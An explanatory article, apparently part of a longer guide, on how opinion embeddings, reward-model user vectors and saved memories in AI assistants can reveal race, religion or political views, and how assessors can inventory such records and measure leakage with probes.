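# Inferring protected attributes from opinion embeddings in AI systems

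## What an opinion embedding is and why it may reveal race, religion or politics

An opinion embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person by the opinions they have stated and those a system predicts they hold. AI assistants and recommender systems can use it to adapt to someone without asking for their race, religion or party. But opinions differ, on average, between races, religions and parties, so the embedding may contain information about all three. Anyone assessing such a system faces three separate questions, since a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: whether someone could recover the attribute from the embedding, whether information about the attribute changes what the system does, and whether a legal rule applies.

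An imaginary assistant learns, over some weeks of conversation, where a user stands on 20 issues. Some are political (benefits for the poor, gun laws, policing), some touch on religion (abortion, prayer in schools), and a few seem to concern neither, such as how much swearing is acceptable in a film. The assistant turns the 20 stances into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of other users and places the user in one of six latent groups. A latent group is a set of users whom a system groups by similarity in its representation, with no declared label. The group then determines the tone of the assistant's answers, the sources it cites and what it recommends. The user has never told the assistant their race, religion or party, and the database has no field for them. *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) describes a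 similar design built from American survey answers, in which the six groups had distinct mixes of party and race.

### How the numbers predict an answer

One way to make such an embedding is collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films and products. Each user *i* gets a short list of numbers *u*ᵢ, and each question *j* gets a list *q*ⱼ of the same length. The system predicts the user's answer by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the results, which gives the inner product *u*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ. The numbers start out arbitrary, and the fitting procedure adjusts them to make the sum of (*u*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ − *r*ᵢⱼ)² over all known answers as small as possible, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the answer user *i* actually gave to question *j*.

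An example with two numbers per user shows the effect. It uses two of the 20 questions, with answers from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour) in steps of 0.25. Ana and Ben have answered both questions. Chloe has never mentioned gun laws, but her views on the other 19 issues are enough to determine her two numbers.

| User | Embedding | Higher benefits for the poor: *q* = (0.8, 0.1) | Stricter gun laws: *q* = (0.7, 0.2) |
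|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1.0, 0.2) | answered 0.75, inner product 0.82 | answered 0.75, inner product 0.74 |
| Ben | (0.2, 0.9) | answered 0.25, inner product 0.25 | answered 0.25, inner product 0.32 |
| Chloe | (0.9, 0.3) | answered 0.75, inner product 0.75 | no answer, inner product 0.69 |

For Chloe and gun laws, the sum is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the nearest step on the scale is 0.75, "somewhat in favour". The assistant has now inferred an opinion that Chloe never expressed. It can also measure how alike people are by the distance between them. Ana and Chloe are 0.14 apart, while Ben is more than 0.9 from either, so a procedure that groups people by distance would put the two women together. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes its embeddings of survey respondents in much the same way. They begin as random numbers, and training moves them until people who are close together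 tend to share beliefs.

Neither coordinate has a label. The procedure keeps whatever pattern best accounts for the answers. If party loyalty is the strongest pattern in a population, the first coordinate will track party, even though the data doesn't include anyone's party.

### Why designers prefer opinions to labels, and why critics are suspicious

People who share a demographic label disagree with one another, so a person's own ratings and answers are better evidence of what that person prefers than the label is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work on representing human disagreement, adds that a demographic phrase in a prompt may trigger an exaggerated association.

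Experiments mostly support this. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, much as an embedding would represent them in numbers. They then measured how much the description helped a second model predict the person's remaining ratings. It helped more than a full set of demographic facts in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, though two of the five were small and gave noisy results. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers, where political affiliation predicted a great deal. Opinions can do better even when the target is a demographic group. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) built value profiles for 22 groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, and on most dimensions these profiles steered a model to a group's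 most common answer more accurately than the group's name did. Representing people by their values may also be fairer, because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, people can choose and endorse their values but not choose their country of birth.

Critics point to a precedent at Facebook, which between 2016 and 2020 let advertisers in the United States target three "ethnic affinity" categories: African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. Phan and Wark (2021), in *What Personalisation Can Do for You!*, describe how the company assigned users to these categories based on their behaviour and expressed preferences, without collecting data on race. A spokesperson said the African American label meant only that users "like African-American content". Speicher and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, note the same clarification, which followed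 press scrutiny and a civil rights lawsuit. Phan and Wark argue that dropping the categories did not end the problem, because any system that groups people by similarity can generate substitutes for race. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, argues from a legal perspective that affinity for a group and membership of it cannot be treated as strictly unrelated.

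The comparison with the six latent groups is imperfect because Facebook named its categories after ethnicities, while the assistant's groups have only numbers. The lack of names makes a racial pattern harder to notice, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Wu and Bodhwani also warn against assuming that a latent component corresponds to a community or social group just because it predicts people's choices well. The critics' concern is still a good reason to measure whether the six groups correlate with race.

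### Proxies, and opinions that are themselves the sensitive fact

A protected attribute is a trait on which an anti-discrimination law restricts differing treatment, and the list varies by law. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* names nine, including race (which covers colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins) and religion or belief, but not political party as such. Data protection law uses a different list. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives stricter protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, and to several other kinds of data, such as health data. Lawyers call these special category data.

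A proxy is a variable that carries information about an attribute the system does not record. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data omit skin colour but include postcodes, which can correlate with it. A proxy can also combine several facts. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a résumé, which may reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, whose entries may do so only in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls these simple and complex proxies. Twenty opinions taken together are a complex proxy.

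A combination of stances can reveal much more about a user's race than a single stance. Suppose a racial group makes up a tenth of the assistant's users, and each of 20 stances is 1.3 times as common inside the group as outside it. One such stance raises the probability that a user belongs to the group only from 10% to about 13%. If a user holds all 20, and the stances are independent of one another within each group, the factors multiply to 1.3²⁰, or about 190, and the probability rises to about 95%. The true gain is smaller because few people hold all 20 stances and real opinions are far from independent (someone who wants stricter gun laws probably wants higher benefits too). Measuring the actual gain requires testing.

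The opinions in the example are only proxies for race. People of every race hold any given view on policing, so inferring someone's race from that view can produce a wrong answer. A stance on gun laws, however, is already a political opinion in the ordinary sense, whether or not it meets the legal tests. An assistant that stores 0.75 for Ana under "stricter gun laws" has therefore recorded a political opinion. It would still have to infer her party, though that is a small step. Religion can be stated or inferred. An answer to whether God exists states a religious belief, while a stance on abortion is a political opinion that may also serve as a proxy for religion.

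This difference changes what a test can show. If competent attempts to predict race from the embedding fail, that is reasonable evidence that it contains little information about race. Failing to predict party is much weaker evidence that it contains little about politics, because a user with an unusual mix of views may fit no party and still have political opinions. The difference also affects the remedies. An engineer might remove racial information from the embedding and keep most of its value, but removing political opinions would defeat much of its purpose. Chloe's 0.69 poses a separate problem because it is a guess about a political opinion that she did not disclose and may not hold.

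### Leakage and use

Leakage, the degree to which someone can recover a protected attribute from a representation, varies a great deal with the questions asked. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into clusters by their value profiles, without access to demographic data. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals. In a second dataset, where people had judged how toxic conversations with a chatbot were, the four clusters had almost the same demographic makeup and differed largely in their members' tolerance for offensive language. Answers to an assistant's 20 questions about film dialogue would probably leak less about a person's party than answers to questions about gun laws.

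A person's values do not always reveal the rest of their profile. *ExpertIVS* (2026) used language-model agents to reconstruct people's demographic details from narratives of their values alone, and average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenya to 59.2% for the United Kingdom. On average, then, the narratives revealed limited demographic information, although a single attribute can be much easier to infer than the rest.

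An assistant uses information about an attribute when that information changes its behaviour. Leakage can exist without use. For example, an analyst may be able to recover race from the assistant's embeddings even though the company has not yet switched the six groups on and every user gets the same answers. This can also happen inside a working system. The standard way to measure leakage is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a network may carry leftover information that its later computation never uses.

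*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts for others no longer affected the model's prediction. In the middle layers, the swap did change the prediction, even though probes recovered little there. A weak probe result therefore does not prove harmlessness either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2021 by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted the information a probe had detected and found that the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the deletion mattered.

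When an assistant does use information about a protected attribute, it may do no harm. Suppose a user whose stances suggest regular worship asks what to do in Leeds at the weekend, and the assistant lists a choral service third instead of eighth. Information about religion has changed the answer, but the user has lost nothing, provided the other suggestions are still there.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers with and without a user profile or retrieved memories, and found that personalised answers contained fewer of the useful options. The chance of losing a useful option varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with a user's political orientation, cites earlier research in which models that had inferred a user's race gave answers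 that reflected racial stereotypes.

However, a gap between groups does not prove that a system uses information about the protected attribute. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to pick 10 posts at a time from pools of 100, written by people whose demographics were known from a survey. Given only the text, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points. They also strongly favoured posts on news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of the posts by authors in that age group and 15.3% of the posts by authors aged 18 to 24. A preference for news could therefore produce an age gap even if the models used no information about age. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and other measured features, most of the demographic associations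 shrank but did not disappear, and they could not rule out that the models encode something about who is writing. They write that a stronger test would connect the recoverable information directly to the selection. For the assistant with six groups, that would mean altering only what the embedding holds about race and checking whether the recommendations change.

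## Find where an assistant records or infers a user's opinions

An assessment starts with an inventory of every place where the system holds information about a user's opinions. These may include a database table called "preferences", a vector of unlabelled numbers, the user-specific settings of a model that scores answers, a written profile, notes saved from earlier conversations, and the activations a model computes while producing a reply. An assessor who overlooks one of these may test the wrong record for leakage or approve a deletion procedure that leaves a copy behind.

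*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides personalisation into two functions. The first turns a user's signals *s* (messages, ratings, survey answers) into a representation *z* = *f*(*s*). The second produces an answer *y* = *g*(*x*, *z*) from the prompt *x* and that representation. An assessor can look for *z* by listing everything the user supplies, then finding which processes read it and what they write. The assessor can also list every feature that differs between users, such as tone or recommendations, and trace its inputs. If no process reads a record, the company may be able to delete it. If no record explains why a feature varies between users, the assessor has probably missed one.

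For each record, the assessor notes whether the user stated the opinion or the system predicted it, how long the company keeps it, which functions read it and whether deleting the source also deletes the copy.

### Learned user vectors

The design by Li and colleagues is similar enough to the example assistant to show what an assessor would find. They used OpinionQA, which contains the answers of 18,339 people to 1,476 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, so "worry a lot", "worry a little" and "not worry at all" became 0, 0.5 and 1. The result is a table *R* with about 27 million cells, many of them empty because the polls asked different questions.

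Matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two much thinner ones, *R* ≈ *UQ*ᵀ. Each row of *U* is a person's embedding and each row of *Q* is a question's, with 16 numbers per row. The fitting minimises the squared error over the known answers, as in the earlier example with two numbers per user. The two thinner tables contain about 317,000 numbers in total, compared with 27 million cells in the full table. To add a new person, Li and colleagues kept the question vectors fixed and fitted only that person's 16 numbers.

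They then grouped the embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. They chose six clusters because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

A language model cannot process a 16-number embedding directly. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network, with 32 hidden units, to turn the embedding into a prefix, a set of vectors that each layer of the model processes as if one extra token came before the question. Training changed only this network's weights, not the language model's. To steer the model towards a group instead of a person, they fed the network the centre of the cluster. The prefix contains no words, so searching an assistant's logged prompts for "conservative" or "Catholic" would not reveal it.

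The study tested four language models on held-back answers. Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that a model predicted correctly, averaged over people.

| What the model received about the person | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the question | 26.5–36.1% |
| 13 demographic traits, in words | 31.9–38.4% |
| Average embedding of the person's party (6 categories) | 52.9–55.7% |
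| Centre of the person's cluster (6 clusters) | 54.2–55.8% |
| Centre of the person's cluster (50 clusters) | 58.7–59.9% |
| The person's own embedding | 60.0–61.8% |

Li and colleagues report improvements of 57% to 77% over the best prompt for each model, but the prompted models had no training on the survey. The party averages are a fairer comparison because they went through the same trained network, and the individual embeddings beat them by 5 to 8 percentage points. The six clusters beat the party averages by at most 1.4 points, so knowing someone's unlabelled cluster was about as useful for predicting their answers as knowing their party.

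For people who were not in the network's training data, accuracy rose from 39–41% with one known answer to 51–55% with 20 and 53–59% with 100. The example assistant knows 20 stances, so its accuracy would be around 51–55%, close to that of the party averages on a different set of people.

### What the six clusters contained

Two of the clusters leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. One cluster was mostly Black and Hispanic, while the other five were mostly White, like the sample as a whole. In two clusters, most members had a postgraduate education. In two others, including the mostly Black and Hispanic one, most had only finished high school. Every cluster was still mixed, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that people with different demographic traits can share opinions.

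These figures describe the clusters' composition but don't test for leakage. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users belong to a racial minority, and one latent group has 50 members, 30 of them from that minority. The minority makes up most of that group, but its other 70 members are in other groups, and their group numbers would not identify them as belonging to the minority. Conversely, all six groups could have the same racial mix while the embeddings, which hold far more detail than a group number, still separated people by race. Only trying to predict the attribute for individuals can show whether the embeddings leak it.

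Some of the survey questions also ask directly about parties, such as how well the Democratic Party represents "the interests of people like you". In one Republican-leaning cluster, 88% answered "not at all well", compared with 18% of the whole population. An embedding fitted to that answer contains party allegiance directly, because the person stated it. An assessor should list such questions separately and refit the embedding without them to see how much the remaining opinions reveal.

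The opinions published for the clusters should also be read with care. In the second Republican-leaning cluster, 99% supposedly want more legal immigration to be a top priority, 98% think a non-white majority by 2050 would be very good for the country, and more than 99% think being Jewish helps people a lot to get ahead. Figures this uniform and extreme look more like a by-product of the fitting, perhaps of predicted answers filling empty cells, than like real opinions. A description of a latent group should be based on answers its members actually gave.

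Li and colleagues also used older models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Falcon, which date from 2021 to 2023 and have at most 7 billion parameters. This does not affect what the embeddings reveal about people, because the embeddings do not depend on the language model. But a current assistant might respond to them more or less strongly than these models did.

### Newer designs

The closest successor is *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a system trained on American and British answers to the World Values Survey. It represents each person by 32 numbers. A second network turns these into a steering vector, which the system adds to the language model's activations at its tenth layer. VISTA also chooses which question to ask next and when to stop. On average it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions, with 94% of the accuracy gain that a person's full set of answers would have given. Even a short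 welcome quiz therefore belongs in the inventory.

The steering vectors varied most along a line that Xu and colleagues identify as religious traditionalism, which runs from secular views to religious values, traditional ethics and opposition to immigration. Nobody had set the system up to look for religion, though the survey included questions about it. For people not included in its training, the steered model's position on this line correlated at 0.73 with the position calculated from their own answers.

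It is hard to tell from VISTA's output that the system has used a profile. In a test on a different survey, Xu and colleagues had a model write short opinion texts for 686 people. When the prompt included a person's general beliefs about the world, 77.6% of the texts recited them, compared with 0.9% when VISTA encoded the same beliefs as a vector.

Other designs store information about the user in the model's weights. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first trains one shared adjustment to a language model on everybody's survey answers, then fits a small correction for each user from as few as 20 to 40 answers. Fitting each correction takes a minute or two on one processor. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a vector inferred from a few interactions to rescale a shared adjustment. Such corrections may be stored in a folder of model files, one per user, so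 an assessor who searches only databases would miss them.

It is unclear whether these methods are better than showing a strong model what the user said before. *Aplaud* compares them with GPT-5, which received the five most relevant past answers in its prompt. The per-user corrections, applied to much smaller models, did better on three topics from the Pew Research Center's polls, reaching about 80% against GPT-5's 70% on trust in science. On the General Social Survey, GPT-5 did better than the corrections, with 51% against 40% to 46%, but one method with no user-specific component reached 56%. Opinions taken from elsewhere seem to help even less. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from data outside a survey's domain rarely predicted a demographic group's answers better than basic demographic facts. A company with a well-organised store of past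 conversations may therefore have little need for an embedding, so the absence of one does not show that the assistant ignores opinions.

### Preference groups in reward models

A reward model scores candidate answers by how much people would like them. Developers use the scores to train an assistant or to choose among drafts. The model learns from comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and these choices can express religious or political values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply suggests that the user's faith can support them, and another says that healing takes time. Someone who regularly picks the first kind of reply reveals something about their religion, even if the log contains only their clicks.

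A standard reward model averages over everyone. Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, adds a vector for each user. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden vector *z*. The reward model then scores each answer given *z*, and the chance that this user prefers answer A to answer B is

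P(A over B | *z*) = exp(*r*(A, *z*)) / [exp(*r*(A, *z*)) + exp(*r*(B, *z*))].

If the reward model gives the religious reply 1.5 and the secular one 0.5 under Ana's *z*, the predicted chance that she prefers the religious reply is about 73%. Under Ben's *z* the scores might be reversed, and the predicted chance that he prefers the religious reply would then be about 27%.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of shared prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences represented as points in space. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two prototypes has an ideal point at 0.8*p*₁ + 0.2*p*₂, and the model predicts that they will prefer whichever answer lies closer to it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like partial membership of latent groups. To place a new user, the system learns only their weights and keeps everything else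 fixed. Chen and colleagues expect subgroups to share preferences partly because of demographic, educational or cultural similarities, which is a reason to test whether the weights leak protected attributes. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses groups more directly. It embeds descriptions of users' preferences and clusters them with K-means to obtain its starting prototypes.

Storage differs between these systems, and sometimes between users of the same system. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), the software caches the weights of training participants but computes a new user's weights when they are needed, from a small set of that user's choices. An assessor who asked only about new users might wrongly conclude that the company keeps no weights.

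A stored vector may also do very little to predict a user's choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, another collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, a user's own fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than a random other user's did. The method did find personal preferences in artificial data with strong built-in differences, where a user's own preferences beat another user's by 40 points.

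Eldagla and colleagues also found that LoRe, an earlier method with per-user weights, scored lower than in its published results, which a bug had affected. These findings cast doubt on the benefit of personal weights in ordinary preference data, but they come from one family of models and cannot rule out weaker effects. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10% to 25% on language tasks in which users' preferences conflicted. Personal weights should stay in the inventory either way, because they may reveal something about the user even if they don't improve predictions.

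### Written value profiles

Some systems store a description in words instead of numbers. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, had a language model write value profiles from people's past ratings. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. In OpinionQA, sorting people into two clusters preserved 51% of that information, and eight clusters worked about as well as individual profiles.

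Written profiles are easier to inspect than vectors because an assessor can read them, search them for religious or political terms and show them to users, who could correct them. The profiles are still guesses, as Sorensen and colleagues stress, because different values can explain the same ratings.

Written summaries are also easy to pass on. A vector usually works only with the model it was trained for, but *POPI* found that its written summaries remained useful when other language models read them, including commercial models accessed over the internet. The inventory should therefore record whether the company sends profiles to outside suppliers in prompts.

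### Saved memories

Many assistants save notes about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what these notes contain. It covers 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations. They requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access, then donated it to the study. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

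ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Memories requested in different words, or perhaps in another language, would have counted as unprompted, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify every memory using the GDPR's definitions. It classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. Just over half of the participants had at least one special category memory, even though OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 7% is a rough estimate. Health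 appeared in 61% of the special category memories, so the 7% is mainly evidence about health and much less about politics or religion.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Nearly three quarters of these recorded a desire, such as a wish to change one's life, and 11% recorded a belief. The belief category is broad and includes, for example, a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach, so it does not measure religion or politics.

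GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user wrote, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The same kind of inference could turn a student's request for arguments for gun control into a note that the student supports it. An inventory should therefore keep the sentence that led to each note, where the system still has it.

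The study counted only entries that ChatGPT had saved through its memory tool. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier conversations without saving a memory first. The saved memories that a user can view and delete therefore no longer include everything that may shape an answer, and an assessor needs to check how both functions work at the time of the assessment.

### Internal activations

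Activations are the numbers a language model computes in each layer as it processes text. They may contain information about a user's opinions even if the company stores no profile, because the user's words are in the conversation. Checking this requires a probe. For the inventory, it is enough to know whether any software saves or changes activations.

Systems normally discard activations soon after the model answers, but developers sometimes keep them. For example, Eldagla and colleagues used a reward model's final activations as embeddings of the answers they compared. If a company keeps activations from a user's messages, it has created another record of that user. Systems like VISTA modify activations with a steering vector, so that vector and the network that produces it each need an entry too.

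### An inventory for the example assistant

The table applies the procedure to Chloe, the user who never mentioned gun laws. The retention periods, saved notes and marketing report are invented.

| Record | What it holds about Chloe | How long it lasts | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Everything she has written | 90 days | The program that extracts stances |
| Saved notes | For example, "often asks about rent control" | Until she deletes them | The language model, with every prompt |
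| Stance table | 19 stated opinions and one prediction (0.69 on gun laws) | As long as her account exists | The program that fits embeddings |
| Embedding | (0.9, 0.3) | Replaced weekly, with old copies in backups for a year | The program that assigns groups |
| Latent group | A number from 1 to 6 | Replaced weekly | Tone, choice of sources, recommendations and a monthly marketing report |
| Activations | Possibly her opinions, from the current conversation | Until the answer is complete | The language model |

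If Chloe deletes her conversations, the stance table, the embedding and the guess about gun laws remain. The company would have to delete or recompute those separately. The personalisation team might not have mentioned the marketing report, because it has nothing to do with the assistant's answers. The assessor would find it only by searching for every program that reads the group number.

The inventory also determines what to test. The group number and the embedding both need a leakage test, because the group number controls tone, sources and recommendations, while the embedding holds more detail and stays in the backups. The saved notes reach the language model by a separate route, so a test of the embedding would miss them.

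## Measure how well a protected attribute can be recovered

To measure leakage, an assessor takes users whose race, religion or party they already know, trains a probe to predict that attribute from some of the users' embeddings, and counts how often it is right about the others. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *EXTRACT* with embeddings of 6,040 people, fitted only to their film ratings. They drew equal numbers from the groups they compared, trained a logistic classifier on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. It identified gender correctly 73% of the time and occupation 59% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

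The same procedure works for the example assistant, but the result depends on choices at every step, and labels are usually the hardest part.

### Who makes the inference, and from what

The assessor starts by stating who might infer the attribute, what they can see and where they would find labelled examples. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, assume an attacker who obtains user embeddings from a recommender system, finds some users who have disclosed the attribute and trains a classifier on them to predict it for everyone else. Other attackers see only the recommendations. For the example assistant, the possibilities include these:

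| Who might infer race | What they see | What the probe should receive |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer, or a thief with a stolen backup | Embeddings | The embedding |
| A marketing analyst | The monthly report | The latent group number |
| An outside supplier of the language model | Saved notes, sent with every prompt | The text of the notes |
| A publisher whose pages the assistant recommends | Which users arrive from the assistant | The user's recommendations |

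Each row needs its own test.

### Labels and their errors

The assistant has no field for race, so the labels must come from elsewhere. (Whether the company may lawfully collect them is a matter for data protection law.)

Volunteers are the most direct source of labels. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. People who answer may differ from people who don't. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of disparities right but struggled to estimate their size. In a leakage test, volunteers might hold opinions more typical of their group than other members do, which would make the score too high. The assessor can check whether volunteers differ from other users by training a second probe to tell them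 apart. If the probe succeeds, the leakage score may not apply to users who didn't volunteer.

Public surveys contain both opinions and self-reported traits. The assessor can run respondents' answers through the company's embedding procedure as if they were users, so the company never needs to learn any real user's race. But this works only for questions that the survey and the assistant share, and a survey answer may differ from a stance that software extracted from a conversation. The respondents may also differ from the assistant's users. Some survey answers are missing, and an assessor who fills them in with typical answers from the respondent's racial group puts the label into the inputs.

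Companies in the United States can also estimate race from names and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial makeup of people with surname *s* with the share of each racial group that lives in area *g*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′),

where the sum runs over all racial groups *r*′. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and the area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 67%.

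The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong wherever relatives live near each other. *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that the standard method uses the area alone if a surname is missing from the census table.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared the results of a version that also uses first names with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. This version labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White. The 73.9% accuracy the paper gives for Black voters is instead the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black.

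If such errors were unrelated to people's opinions, they would pull a probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for members and for non-members) towards 50%. The score's distance from 50% would be multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1, where *a* is the share of people labelled as members who are members and *b* is the share of people labelled as non-members who are not. For Black voters in North Carolina, *a* is 0.74 and *b* is 0.90, so a probe with a true score of 75% would appear to score about 66%.

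Real labelling errors are probably related to opinions, because they depend on where people live. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent areas as White, and affluence also affects political views. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender, and found a gap of $2.66 a month between Black and White voters. Labelling errors unrelated to local prices would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. The estimated labels instead gave a gap of $3.42, because their errors were related to local prices. A leakage score based on name-and-address labels could likewise be too high or too low.

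When Osoba and colleagues calculate group averages, they count someone with a 67% probability of being Black as 0.67 of a Black member, rather than assigning each person to a single race. LinkedIn encrypts the individual estimates and deletes them after use. An assessor could use the same weighting to check, across all users, how often a probe trained on volunteers flags each group. This keeps the uncertainty in the calculation but doesn't correct errors in the estimates.

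### Training the probe

Each person must appear in either the training data or the test data, never both. The example company keeps old embeddings in backups for a year, so it may hold 52 nearly identical versions of Chloe's. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, a flexible probe can recognise her and recall her label without having learned anything about race. (If the company refits everything from scratch each week, the coordinates change their meaning, and the assessor should use a single week's embeddings.)

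Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's representations. They then gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels instead. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them.

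| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was far better at memorising. An assessor can run a similar check by giving each user a random label and copying it to all of that user's records. If the data is split correctly by user, the probe should score about 50% on new users. A much higher score suggests that some users are in both the training and test sets.

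A linear probe gives each coordinate of the embedding *z* a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(member | *z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*))).

Logistic regression can miss information contained in a combination of opinions. Suppose members of a religious minority are equally likely to support both higher benefits and abortion restrictions or to oppose both, while other users are equally likely to support only the first or only the second. Half of each group then supports each policy, so logistic regression would give both stances a weight of zero, but a decision tree or a small neural network could separate the groups perfectly.

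The assessor should therefore train both linear and nonlinear probes. Linear probes find information that is easy to read off a representation, but an attacker has no reason to use only those. Feng and colleagues, for instance, used a neural network as the attacker. Memorisation is also less of a risk here, because memorised labels don't help a probe predict the attributes of people it has never seen.

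### Baselines, shuffled labels and uncertainty

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several baselines, including always guessing the most common label and training the probe on a randomised representation. A leakage test also needs a baseline that uses only what the attacker already knows. If region and language predict a user's race with 65% balanced accuracy, and adding the embedding raises this to 70%, the embedding adds 5 percentage points. The embedding may still contain much of the same information as the region, which matters if someone steals the embedding alone.

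The assessor then shuffles the labels among people and retrains the probe, repeating this, for example, 100 times. Guo and colleagues accepted a result only if the true labels performed better than all 100 shuffles, which corresponds to a 1% significance level. Another of their tests shows why shuffling is necessary. They tried to reconstruct the average embedding of each combination of gender and age by adding a vector for gender to a vector for age. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 99.8% with the real averages, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. Shuffled labels gave 96.5% to 99.0%, so a high similarity is weak evidence without this comparison.

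A result that is better than the shuffled results can still be imprecise, so the assessor should report an interval for each group. LinkedIn uses the bootstrap for this. In this method, the assessor draws perhaps 1,000 samples of people from the test data, with replacement, recalculates the result for each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these results.

Small groups produce wide intervals. If a company has labels for 1,000 users, 120 of whom belong to a group, and sets aside a fifth of the users for testing, it tests only 24 members of the group. If the probe identifies 18 of them, the estimate is 75%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Feng and colleagues rotated the split five times so that each person was in the test data once. Doing the same would let the company test all 120 members and narrow the interval to about 67% to 83%.

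### What the scores mean

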